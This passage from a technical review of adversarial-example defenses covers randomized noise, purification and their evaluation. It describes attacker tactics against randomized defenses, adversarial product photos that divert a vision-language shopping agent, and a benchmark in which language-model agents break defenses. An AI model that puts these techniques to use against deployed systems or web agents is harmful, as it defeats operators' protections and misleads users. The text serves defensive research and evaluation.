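| System | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Lowest failure rate | Clean, ImageNet | Lowest failure rate |
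|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.6% | 0% | 74.9% | 0% |
| With noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuned on noisy pictures, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 89.5% | 47.6% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

The noise therefore gives little protection against the best attack when used as a true plug-in, with the classifier unchanged. It weakened some other attacks much more. ECO never failed on CIFAR-10 without the noise but failed on 68.8% of pictures with it, so a test with ECO alone would make the defense look strong. Noise helped much more in front of a classifier that was already robust, and there it lowered clean accuracy by only two or three points.

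An attacker can partly undo the effect of the noise by averaging repeated queries. With ν = 0.02 and a total of 10,000 queries, making ten queries at each point instead of one lowered Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. NES gained less, and on ImageNet its failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the repeats left fewer queries for new steps. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, which is fair for NES but not for Square Attack, where it removed at least half of the failures.

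Deterministic pre-processing also disrupts query attacks by discarding some of the changes they try. Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 448 × 448 to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each block of four. An attack that alters single pixels at random wastes three out of four queries. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can avoid this waste by changing only the pixels that are kept. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini showed in *Preprocessors Matter!* (2023) that query attacks recover their effectiveness when they account for the pre-processor in this way.

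The attacker may be able to work out what the pre-processor does without being told. In the shrinking example, they could submit pairs of pictures that differ only in the pixels they suspect the service drops. If the two scores are identical in several such pairs, the guess is probably right. Random noise makes this test harder because the scores then differ anyway, but averaging many queries would still reveal a consistent difference.

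### Trying again

A random defense that works most of the time can still fail an operator who faces a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10%, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds with probability 88%, and seven attempts give a better-than-even chance. The attacker needs no gradients or scores, only a way to resubmit the picture and see whether it worked. Lucas and colleagues studied this persistent attacker in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*.

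Robust accuracy is usually measured with one try per picture, so it doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. Two systems can both have 90% accuracy under attack by this measure. In one, a tenth of the attacked pictures are always misclassified and the rest never are, so retrying gains the attacker nothing. In the other, every attacked picture is misclassified one time in ten, so accuracy falls to 12% after twenty tries. Testers can tell the two apart by running each attacked picture many times and reporting how often it is misclassified.

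Voting makes retrying much less effective if the attack usually fails. If the attack succeeds on 10% of draws, a majority vote over 15 draws is wrong about once in 30,000 times.

An operator could also fix the random draw for each picture, for instance by computing it from the picture and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same file always gives the same answer. But the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one level. Limiting the number of submissions is more useful, although it doesn't help when the victim processes the picture repeatedly without the attacker resubmitting it. For example, every automated visitor that purifies a manipulated picture on a public web page makes a new draw.

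Switching at random between purifiers is also vulnerable to transfer. If, for each input, a system randomly picked one of the eight purifiers that Wang and colleagues tested, a single PGDTransfer image would succeed on the first try about 80% of the time, at least if the attacker had the classifier.

### Purifiers in front of web agents

Plug-in defenses have a practical use in software agents that browse the web, because anyone who publishes a page can show the agent an altered picture. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. In the main task, the agent sees a web-shop page with five products and must choose the one it was asked for. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it instead.

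The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defense, and made eight perturbations for each of 60 pages. The perturbation budget was 64/255, large enough for people to see the change but too small to hide what the product is. Some of the perturbations were optimised to survive the compression, rescaling, blur and noise that pictures often go through on the web. Without a defense, at least one of the eight perturbations diverted the agent on 43 of the 60 pages.

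The main purifier was DC-4, a faster version of the DCDefense purifier from the transfer experiment. It splits the page into overlapping tiles, adds noise to each tile, then removes the noise with four passes through a diffusion model. The stronger version adds more noise outside the areas that the agent's model attends to most. Lin and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that ran for 60 steps, using exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and two random draws per step. In the table, "clean cost" is the percentage-point loss of accuracy on unattacked pages, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

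| Defense | Clean cost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defense | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
| DC-4 | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4, stronger noise | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |

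DC-4 protected the agent much better than JPEG for the same loss of accuracy on clean pages. It also did better on 273 further pages against an attacker unaware of the defense, keeping 83.2% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the best simple transformation with a similar loss on clean pages. DC-4's accuracy was 30 points lower when the attacker knew about the defense, even though the attack was short. That test used only 60 pages, so the true accuracy under this attack could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

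Lin and colleagues have good reason to call the adaptive results upper bounds on robust accuracy. When they continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 pages, the fixed-noise purifier lost another 15 points, while DC-4 lost 2.5. But DC-4 had 97.5% accuracy on those pages before the extension, compared with 57.5% on all 60, so either the pages were unusually easy or the scoring was different. Its small drop is therefore weak evidence that the main attack on DC-4 had converged. They report no such check for the stronger version, which has the best adaptive score. More noise makes each gradient noisier, so some of the stronger version's 23-point lead over DC-4 may come from a weaker attack.

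Choosing which regions to purify made little difference. Without the mask that adds extra noise to the areas the model attends to, DC-4's accuracy against the unaware attacker was 84.2%, a difference of 3.3 points that could be due to chance. SSNI, which estimates a suitable noise level from each picture, scored 56.7%, while a fixed level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount scored 75.0%. SSNI did worse because it hardly raised its estimate when the perturbation was smooth. Most of the protection therefore comes from the overall noise level.

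On a second task, in which the agent answers questions about text in photographs, the loss on clean pictures depended on how the defense was implemented. Shrinking the picture to 256 × 256, as many diffusion purifiers do, lowered the score by 35.7 points [29.5, 42.0]. DC-4, working on tiles at full size, lost 10.8 points with single draws and 4.0 points [0.5, 7.6] with a vote over 20 draws. At 1.41 seconds per draw, though, the vote takes about 28 seconds per picture.

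On the text task with a budget of 8/255, DC-4 kept 87.6% accuracy against unaware attackers on 126 pictures, while the undefended agent kept 22.8%. Lin and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on this task. Their JPEG results show that an attacker can prepare even for an unknown defense. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy when the attacker had optimised for qualities between 60 and 95. Adding a perturbation optimised for qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1%.

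### How much work is it to break a defense?

Some protection comes from the expertise needed to write an adaptive attack. If software can write such attacks, a defense that works mainly because nobody has examined it will not last long.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language-model agents could break defenses. Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within a fixed perturbation limit, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures fell below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects, including purifiers, detectors and adversarially trained networks, and 24 that Google rewrote as clear exercises for a self-study course.

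In March 2025, the best agent on the real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but fewer real defenses. The paper gives the second agent's success rate on the real code as 13% in one place and 17% in another.

The agents worked in four stages, and the last stage they completed shows where they got stuck. The table gives the number of real defenses, out of 51, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each stage.

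| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole system differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before any attack began, often because the research code was old or badly documented. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a software library that has since changed a lot. Complicated pre-processing often made it hard for the agents to run a defense or compute its gradient. When a defense had misleading gradients, the agents never found the right fix, although BPDA and EOT are designed for this problem. The agents were therefore much better at applying a standard attack to tidy code than at adapting one to an unusual defense.

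The score of 11 out of 51 also slightly understates the agents' ability, because some defenses may be impossible to break by this definition. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under the best known attacks.

The attacks were cheap, with model costs of $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. A full run over all 75 defenses took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defense. Newer models have replaced all the ones that Carlini and colleagues tested, so the 2025 scores are best read as a minimum for what such agents can now do.
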